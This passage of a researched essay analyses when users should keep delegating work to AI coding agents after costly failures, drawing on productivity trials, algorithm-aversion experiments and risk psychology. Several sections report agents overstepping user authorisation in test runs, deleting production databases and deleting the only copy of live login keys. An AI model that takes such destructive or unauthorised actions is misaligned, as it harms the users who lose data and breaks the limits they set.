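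The firm can allow for this by counting each old task as a fraction of a task. If it counts each one as a tenth, its belief after the failure changes from Beta(2, 1198) to Beta(0.2, 119.8). The estimate is still 0.17%, but new evidence will now move it much further. If the new version has one costly failure in its first 100 tasks, the estimate rises to 0.55% and the firm should stop. With the old evidence at full weight, the estimate would have risen only to 0.23%.

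A new version therefore makes an agent's past record, good or bad, weaker evidence of how it will perform, but doesn't by itself lower the estimated failure rate. A user who goes back because "they've fixed it" needs some evidence of the fix, such as Replit's separation of test data from live data, which customers could check for themselves.

### What the user would do instead

The gain g depends on whether the user would otherwise use another agent, assign the work to an employee, do it by hand or leave it undone. Each alternative has its own costs and failure rate. If an engineer doing the firm's server jobs would delete the database once in 2,000 tasks, that risk costs $10 per task, and the agent's break-even rate rises from 0.5% to 0.55%. Good figures on how often people cause such losses in comparable work are hard to find, so users may compare an agent with an imaginary employee who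 never makes mistakes.

People may still do better work than agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. Having to fix or redo poor work reduces the gain from delegating. But this finding doesn't show whether an agent or an employee is more likely to delete the database.

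Changing to another agent is often the easiest alternative, and a natural experiment suggests that it can have little effect on developers' output. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 developers who had used it, most of whom fell back on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model with a lower score on coding tests. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that were accepted within a week. Compared with a control group, the developers' acceptance rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They didn't slow down either, proposing 5.0 changes a day during the suspension and 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

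However, these developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, and they could stay with the same coding tool. Moving to another company's product, with new settings and integrations, would probably disrupt their work more. Acceptance is also an insensitive measure, since more than 90% of changes went through anyway and, in a sample, the developers accepted 95% of them themselves. A harder task can reveal a bigger difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

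A one-off switching cost has to be spread over the tasks that follow. Suppose the firm could spend $1,000 to move to an agent with an estimated failure rate of 0.10% instead of 0.17%. The firm would save about $13 per task and recover the cost after 75 tasks. For a firm that delegates every day, a switching cost of this size is a weak reason to stay with an agent that has just failed.

Lost skill is harder to account for. Suppose the firm's engineer used to do a job in an hour but now needs an hour and a half, because the agent has done it for the past year. The agent now appears to save more than it did, and the break-even rate goes up, although the agent is no better. This is correct for today's decision, since the engineer really is slower. But the firm should have counted the lost skill against delegating from the start, and few firms are likely to have done so.

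Losing skill may also make the agent less useful to its users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5% to 7%. These figures compare different people, so they don't show what happens to an expert whose skills decline. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't assume the agent will make up for whatever its staff forget.

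### Whether users know what they gain

The $100 in the example is the firm's own estimate, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The best evidence comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

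Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

If the true gain is negative, no failure rate is low enough to justify delegating, and a user who believes in a 20% saving won't notice. The developers had just worked both with and without AI, and that experience hadn't corrected their belief. But they were experts on mature projects with demanding standards, where AI could help less, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same result elsewhere or with later models.

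METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for new recruits was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

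The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that might take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The first trial may also have been affected, since a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

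Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks in the second trial and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. A user could therefore be right about which jobs to delegate and still overestimate the benefit.

Users' estimates of how much AI helps them have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which helps explain why a bad failure might not put people off. But METR doubts some of the answers.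 Of seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, two had public work that METR could inspect, and both had overstated their gains.

The speedup from AI can be larger than the gain in value because people take on different work once AI makes it faster. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code, so the same workload takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pieces of code. This new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, an apparent gain of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value is somewhere between the two figures. The gap between speedup and value can be much larger for work nobody would have done without AI. If an agent builds a dashboard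 that would have cost $500 in labour but is worth $50 to the firm, the firm gains at most $50.

Further gains are lost between writing code and finishing a product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise as much. Review became a bottleneck because it took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds that results were most positive when researchers asked people how productive they felt, and more often neutral or negative when they measured output.

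Gains appear to be larger at the companies that build AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the amount of code Anthropic produces that agents have more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic's researchers are unusually well placed to benefit from agents, so other users can't assume they would gain as much.

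Overall, the evidence suggests that agents now save many users time, but less than those users think. Overestimating the gain can change whether it makes sense to carry on. If the firm's true gain is $50 per task instead of $100, its break-even rate falls to 0.25%. It should then carry on if its estimated failure rate is 0.17%, but stop if the estimate is 0.37%.

### Whether users know how often agents fail

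Users know even less about p, because costly failures are rare and few people have done enough tasks to measure how often they happen. A firm that has seen no failures in 200 tasks can rule out only rates above about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which is three times the break-even rate in the example. Ruling out rates above 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.02% would take about 15,000.

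Published failure rates often don't solve this problem because they measure something else. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2% of test runs. The researchers turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the set-up. Changing only the harness could raise GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from about 14% to 19%, so an update to the harness can make old evidence less reliable even when the model stays the same.

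The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations that had already led agents to overstep, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. If 19.2% were the probability of a $20,000 loss, failures would cost the firm an average of $3,840 per task, and nobody should delegate a task to save $100.

Overstepping also often does little or no harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete, and whose agent deletes some promotions. She has good reason to be annoyed, but she has lost nothing she wanted. In the tests, 36.6% of the oversteps came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Even when the action is harmful, the harm may not outweigh the value of the task. A serious failure can also happen without overstepping,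 as when Grigorev approved the command that deleted his platform.

To estimate p from an overstepping rate, a user would need to know what share of oversteps end in a serious loss. Even if agents overstepped in 19.2% of the firm's tasks, delegating would still pay as long as fewer than about one overstep in 38 cost the firm $20,000 and there were no other costly failures. Users can't rely on agents to keep that share low by being more careful when more is at stake. When Zhang and colleagues compared matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so was directly harmful and 20.8% where it wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

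The share depends heavily on what the agent can reach and whether the user can undo the damage. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from another study in which Claude Code, while cleaning up files, deleted the only copy of the login keys for a live system. If a second copy had been stored elsewhere, restoring the keys might have taken a few minutes.

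## Algorithm aversion: why seeing an error does not always end use

By the expected-value rule, a single failure often doesn't justify stopping delegation. But the best-known experiments on how people react to machine errors suggest that many will stop anyway. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person would. On a simple reading of that research, Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane would all have given up on agents.

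### The original experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) coined the term and reported five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applications and predicted how the students later ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

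The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% larger in the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This held even for participants who had seen both the model and a person make forecasts, 83% of whom had just seen the model do better. Seeing a person's errors had no significant effect on how often participants chose the person.

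Some of the loss of confidence was reasonable. Before seeing any forecasts, people in one study expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it got only 6 right. People who saw it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high. Their mistake was to bet on a human forecaster who was even less accurate than the model.

The effect is also smaller than the term suggests. In their largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of those who hadn't seen it perform, 63% bet on it. Seeing it perform, errors included, lowered that share to 55%, which is still a majority.

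*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on an algorithm's advice after it erred. It also describes a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of algorithm aversion, including false expectations and a lack of perceived control.

### A little control over the output

In the 2015 experiments, anyone who chose the model had to accept all of its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) relaxed that rule. In its first study, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test, after learning that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

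In a later study, people were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. Without that option, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people probably cared most about having some say in the result.

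In those studies, people only read about the model's errors. The fourth study, with 818 people, comes closer to the decision a user faces after a failure. For the first ten forecasts, half the participants had to accept the model's output, and the rest could adjust it. All participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more: the model alone, their own judgment alone, or the model with adjustments.

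Among people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it alone, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it. Only those forced to accept it became significantly less satisfied and less confident when they learned the results. Adjusting the model was the most popular choice in every group. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that only about 16% of participants stopped using the model altogether. Algorithm aversion therefore looks much weaker when people can adjust a model rather than having to either accept all of its output or stop using it.

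A preregistered experiment replicated the main finding on a new task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and offered them a model whose average error was 80 bikes. People were again more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it. Showing them charts of how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect. As in most of the 2018 studies, though, participants chose before seeing the model make any errors.

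Users can nearly always adjust an agent instead of abandoning it, for example by writing new instructions, which was the change experienced users most often described to Mittal and colleagues. If a token adjustment is enough to keep people using a forecasting model, an instruction that the agent may ignore could be enough to keep them using an agent. None of these experiments involved an agent, so this is only a plausible guess. It would be worrying if true, because a feeling of control would keep people delegating without making failures rarer.

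### Following a robot that has just failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found almost the opposite of algorithm aversion. In the experiment, a robot guided people to a meeting room before a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took some volunteers into the wrong room and went around in a circle twice before reaching the right one. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

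All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. Because that group was small, the true share of people who would follow a robot after seeing it fail could be as low as about 79% (at 95% confidence). Even that is far higher than a strong form of algorithm aversion would predict. The volunteers already knew another way out, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain the result.

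The researchers also tried a stronger failure with several volunteers, in which the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Some still followed it afterwards. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The emergency seems to have mattered. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulation-based research without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) similarly argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. Wagner worked on the 2016 experiment, so this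 view is not independent.

The volunteers may also have followed the robot for reasons unrelated to trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers raised. The volunteers might have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Someone paying for a coding agent has no such reasons to follow it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can rely on a machine right after it fails than that they usually will.

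### What people will pay after seeing AI fail

The studies so far used simple statistical models or a robot. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested generative AI and measured reliance in money. The 577 US adults in the study first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. Each participant was randomly assigned to see it make one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams in half of the groups and on the most complex in the other half.

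Participants then saw new diagrams and bid the most they were willing to pay for the chance to use the tool on each one. A successful diagram earned them $0.50. A computer drew a random price, and if it was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

A risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about the average result, would bid the probability of success multiplied by $0.50. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, the bids should have been $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25:

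| Error rate seen | Average bid | Risk-neutral bid at the same error rate | Success rate implied by the average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

Bids fell as errors rose, and both drops were statistically significant. But people who saw five times as many errors bid only 22% (6 cents) less on average, while the risk-neutral bid fell by 44% (20 cents).

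The average bids were also below the risk-neutral ones at every error rate. Participants didn't necessarily undervalue the tool, because its success rate may have been different in the later tasks, where they had to write their own prompts and didn't see any results until the end. They may have bid less because they expected their prompts to work less well, disliked risk, or took the effort of writing prompts into account.

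But a general discount of this kind can't explain why the bids changed so little. If participants had expected to succeed 60% as often as the tool had in the demonstration, they would have bid $0.27 after one error, as they did, but the other two bids would have been $0.21 and $0.15. Participants may have had opinions about AI that ten examples didn't change much.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since failing at something simple makes a tool look unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones. Regular followers of AI news showed no such pattern,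 perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. If so, experienced users of agents may be less surprised by such errors than newcomers.

The experiment included neither a group that saw a perfect tool nor a human competitor, so it can't show whether people judge AI more harshly than they judge each other. A failed diagram also cost participants less than $0.50. Despite these limits, it is the most direct evidence here that people rely less on generative AI after errors but don't stop using it.

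### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The opposite of algorithm aversion is automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured both in the same people in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

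Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. For only the rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

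The reported rates of aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) were much higher and nearly identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Taken at face value, people reject good AI advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and whatever makes cadets less likely to accept bad advice has little effect on how often they reject good advice.

The aversion figures may be far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this analysis to advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but they report 516 such rounds for the cadets. Only about 524 easy rounds should have included any AI advice at all (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), so the count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right the first time, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

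The results on switching don't have this problem. Across all the rounds, cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested, and 4.6% when they had read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Cadets seem to have cared more about the adviser's preparation than about whether it was a machine. But the experiment doesn't show how people react to a failure, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice.

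### What could reconcile the findings

Having some control is the best-tested explanation because researchers have randomly assigned it and replicated the result. There is less evidence for the type of task as an explanation. The contrast between the staged fire and the calmer simulations fits that explanation, but these were separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

Surveys also show that attitudes to algorithms depend on the task. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, but note that in matters of taste, such as books and jokes, people have relied more on friends. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, report that participants in a study by Castelo and colleagues were averse to algorithms in 77% of the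 tasks they rated. Those ratings measure trust, however, and people may still rely on a system they don't trust. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also cites research suggesting that whether a study finds aversion or appreciation depends partly on whether it makes the human or the algorithm sound more competent.

People may also keep using a faulty system because they have no good alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues designed one of their 2015 studies to test different ways of paying people, but it also bears on this question. All 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own. Some then earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. They were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model than participants with harder targets, although they thought no worse of the model. A user who feels able to do the job alone should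 therefore find it easier to stop using a faulty system. Grigorev could have run Terraform himself, but someone who can't program has no way to finish an app by hand.

Visible benefits may also keep people using a system after an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence from Castelo and colleagues that a system's perceived effectiveness affects people's willingness to rely on it more than their discomfort does. But greater accuracy alone wasn't enough to prevent aversion in the 2015 experiments, where most people who could compare the forecasters had seen the model do better. The model also saved participants no work in that first study, because they had to make all ten forecasts either way. Saving time is the main benefit of an agent, and none of these experiments tested whether it makes people more forgiving.

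None of these studies followed people over weeks of use either. The 2015 participants made one choice at the end of a short session, while someone with a coding agent can quit for a day and return when the next tedious job comes up. The errors also differed. The forecasting models were at least slightly wrong most of the time, and participants could lose at most a $10 bonus, while an agent may finish hundreds of tasks without serious trouble before it deletes a database.

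## How people learn from rare losses

Suppose an agent causes a costly failure in one task out of 1,000 on average. About 61% of users will get through 500 tasks without seeing one (0.999^500), another 30% will see exactly one, and 9% will see two or more. Users who estimate the risk only from their own record will therefore put it at zero or at 0.2% or more, when the true rate is 0.1%.

This can make a bad bet look good. Take the firm from the earlier example, which saves $100 per task but would lose $500,000 in a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it loses an average of $400 per task, or $200,000 over 500 tasks. But after 500 tasks, 61% of such firms would have had no failures and saved $50,000, so their accounts would look just like those of a firm whose agent never fails.

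Users correct the mistake slowly through personal experience. If one task in 1,000 fails, 37% of users still haven't seen a failure after 1,000 tasks. After 3,000 tasks the figure is 5%, but by then the agent may well be running on a new model. A company that handles a million such tasks for its customers would see about 1,000 failures. If it counted them, it could know the failure rate very accurately while most of its customers had seen no sign of a failure.

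### Reading the odds and sampling them

People also choose differently depending on how they learned about a risk, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of them read the odds of two options on a screen and chose one. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, which they could click as often as they liked to see what each one paid. They then chose a button to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student did three of the six problems:

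| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose the better average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
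| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the second row. Students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while those who read the odds tended to choose as if such outcomes were more likely than they were.

The third problem is the closest to delegation. The sure loss of 3 is like the hours a user spends doing a job by hand, and the gamble is like an agent that usually does no harm but occasionally does serious damage. Only 36% took the gamble after reading the odds, compared with 72% after sampling. The gamble's average loss was 3.2 points, so choosing it over the sure loss cost them less than half a cent on average. The result shows that people were more willing to gamble after learning from experience, but not that they would ignore a much larger difference.

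### Two reasons rare losses count for too little

The simplest explanation is that people see too few outcomes. The students typically clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven clicks. In the third problem, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the big loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six took it.

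The number of failures a person can expect to see matters more than the number of attempts. A user who delegates 500 tasks, each with a 0.001 chance of failure, can expect to see 0.5 failures (500 × 0.001). A student who clicks a button seven times, with a 0.1 chance of a loss on each click, can expect to see 0.7 (7 × 0.1). A developer who has used an agent every day for months may therefore know less about its worst failures than the student learns about the button's losses in a minute.

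The other explanation is that people give rare events too little weight even when they have seen them as often as they really occur. One possible reason is that people rely more on recent outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this second explanation is needed. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection from Fox and Hadar, who attribute the gap to sampling error. On that view, people's small samples tend to contain too few rare events, and their choices may be sensible given what they saw. A user with a misleading sample needs better figures, but a user who underweights rare events may take too much risk even with the right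 figures.

The best evidence on both explanations is *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, people who sampled the options and people who read the odds differed in their choices by 9.7 percentage points, in the expected direction. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and, on the same measure, nearly disappeared when both were risky. When there was a safe option, the gap was also larger for rarer events. If this carries over to agents, experience may distort the choice between delegating a job and doing it by hand more than the choice between two agents.

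Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of trials, people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But the gap still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1, in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making people take 100 samples. Some of these methods had side effects, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remains once samples are accurate. The evidence for recency is weaker still. Of 21 studies, 10 found that people gave more weight to what they saw last, nine found no effect of order, and two found that people gave more weight to what they saw first.

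Small samples explain why people start delegating and why they give an agent more access after months without trouble, but they don't explain well why people return after a failure. A user who has seen one failure in 500 tasks has observed a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate in the example, which should make them too cautious. They could still return because they give rare failures too little weight. But if they do that because they rely mostly on recent experience, they should stop delegating at first and gradually return as the failure becomes less recent. That doesn't fit Lemkin, who was using Replit again the next day.

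### How far beliefs move after an error

Another possibility is that users learn from a failure, but too little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) with 240 US adults, who each did 30 trials. The trials covered checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each time, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

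To judge whether a belief had moved far enough, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held it. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Someone who would barely change their mind must hold the belief firmly, as if they had already seen many answers. If n₀ is the number of answers the belief is worth, Bayes' rule says that the t-th answer should move it by

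(outcome − belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the rule required. Other ways of estimating n₀ gave figures of 0.47 to 0.49. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because careless answers to the hypothetical questions would tend to lower the figure.

Updating at about half the proper rate can change whether a user keeps delegating after a failure. Suppose a user puts the chance of a costly failure at 0.1% per task and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 199 tasks. On the next task, the agent deletes a database. If a failure counts as 1, the user's estimate should rise by (1 − 0.001) / 200, or 0.50 percentage points, to 0.60%. A user who moves only 0.52 times as far ends up at 0.36%. At the earlier break-even rate of 0.5%, a user who updates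 fully should stop delegating on the same terms, while one who under-updates will still think it is worthwhile.

Slow updating can also work against the agent. Participants updated too little after successes as well, so a user who starts out too afraid of agents would take longer than necessary to get over it. Slow updating keeps people close to their initial beliefs, which depended partly on temperament. Participants' initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

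Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because, they argue, a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That seems too strict, since skill at one job is usually some evidence of skill at another. But the habit could be harmful with agents, because a user who has seen an agent write good emails may trust it with server work, where its mistakes do far more damage.

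The experiment was very different from losing a database. The AI was wrong in at least one trial out of ten, participants learned of every error immediately, and no single error did them much harm. A sudden, frightening loss might change beliefs much more. Still, the result is consistent with Anthis and colleagues' study, in which people's bids for an AI tool also fell by less than its error rate seemed to justify.

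### Near misses

In all three cases that opened this account, the data was recovered. For the data, these were near misses, events that could have caused a serious loss but did not.

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, where luck helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Pilots seem to make the same mistake. In a study described in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, 142 pilots read about others who had taken off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments,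 and they judged close calls much as they judged safe flights.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't, apparently because the risk felt smaller and not necessarily because they thought failure had become less likely. A user could therefore estimate accurately how often agents delete databases and still feel safe enough to give an agent the password, so asking users for probabilities would not show how safe they feel.

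But a near miss can also frighten people, depending on how they interpret it. In an article on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as a sign that it nearly failed. After an agent deletes a database and the data is recovered, a user can conclude either that deletion isn't so serious or that the data came back only because of a copy nobody knew about.

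The right conclusion depends on what the user was unsure of beforehand. The chance of losing data for good is the chance of a deletion multiplied by the chance that recovery fails, and a near miss is evidence about both. Suppose the user from the last example, who put the chance of deletion at 0.1%, had no idea whether recovery would work and so put its chance of failure at 50%. The estimated risk of permanent loss was then 0.05% per task. The deletion raises the estimated chance of deletion to 0.60%. The successful recovery lowers the estimated chance that recovery fails to about 33%, if the user's original belief carried the weight of one success and one failure. The risk of permanent loss is now 0.60% × 33%, or 0.20%, which is four times the original estimate even with full credit for the recovery.

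But the comforting interpretation can be correct. If the user already had evidence about deletions equivalent to 9,999 tasks, one more deletion would raise their estimate of the deletion rate only to 0.11%. Their estimated risk of permanent loss would fall from 0.05% to 0.04%, because they mainly learned that recovery works. This conclusion is reasonable only if recovery would work again. Lemkin's rollback was a standard Replit feature, so he had some reason to feel reassured. Grigorev had depended on a copy he couldn't see, and he seems to have taken that as a warning, since he then set up his own backups.

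### Learning stops when people quit

Underweighting, slow updating and near misses can all lead people to carry on too readily, but the hot stove effect can lead them to stop too soon. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) introduced the idea. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A user who loses a database in the first week and gives up on agents will never find out whether that was a one-in-100 or a one-in-10,000 event. A user who is too optimistic keeps delegating and eventually sees the evidence that corrects the mistake.

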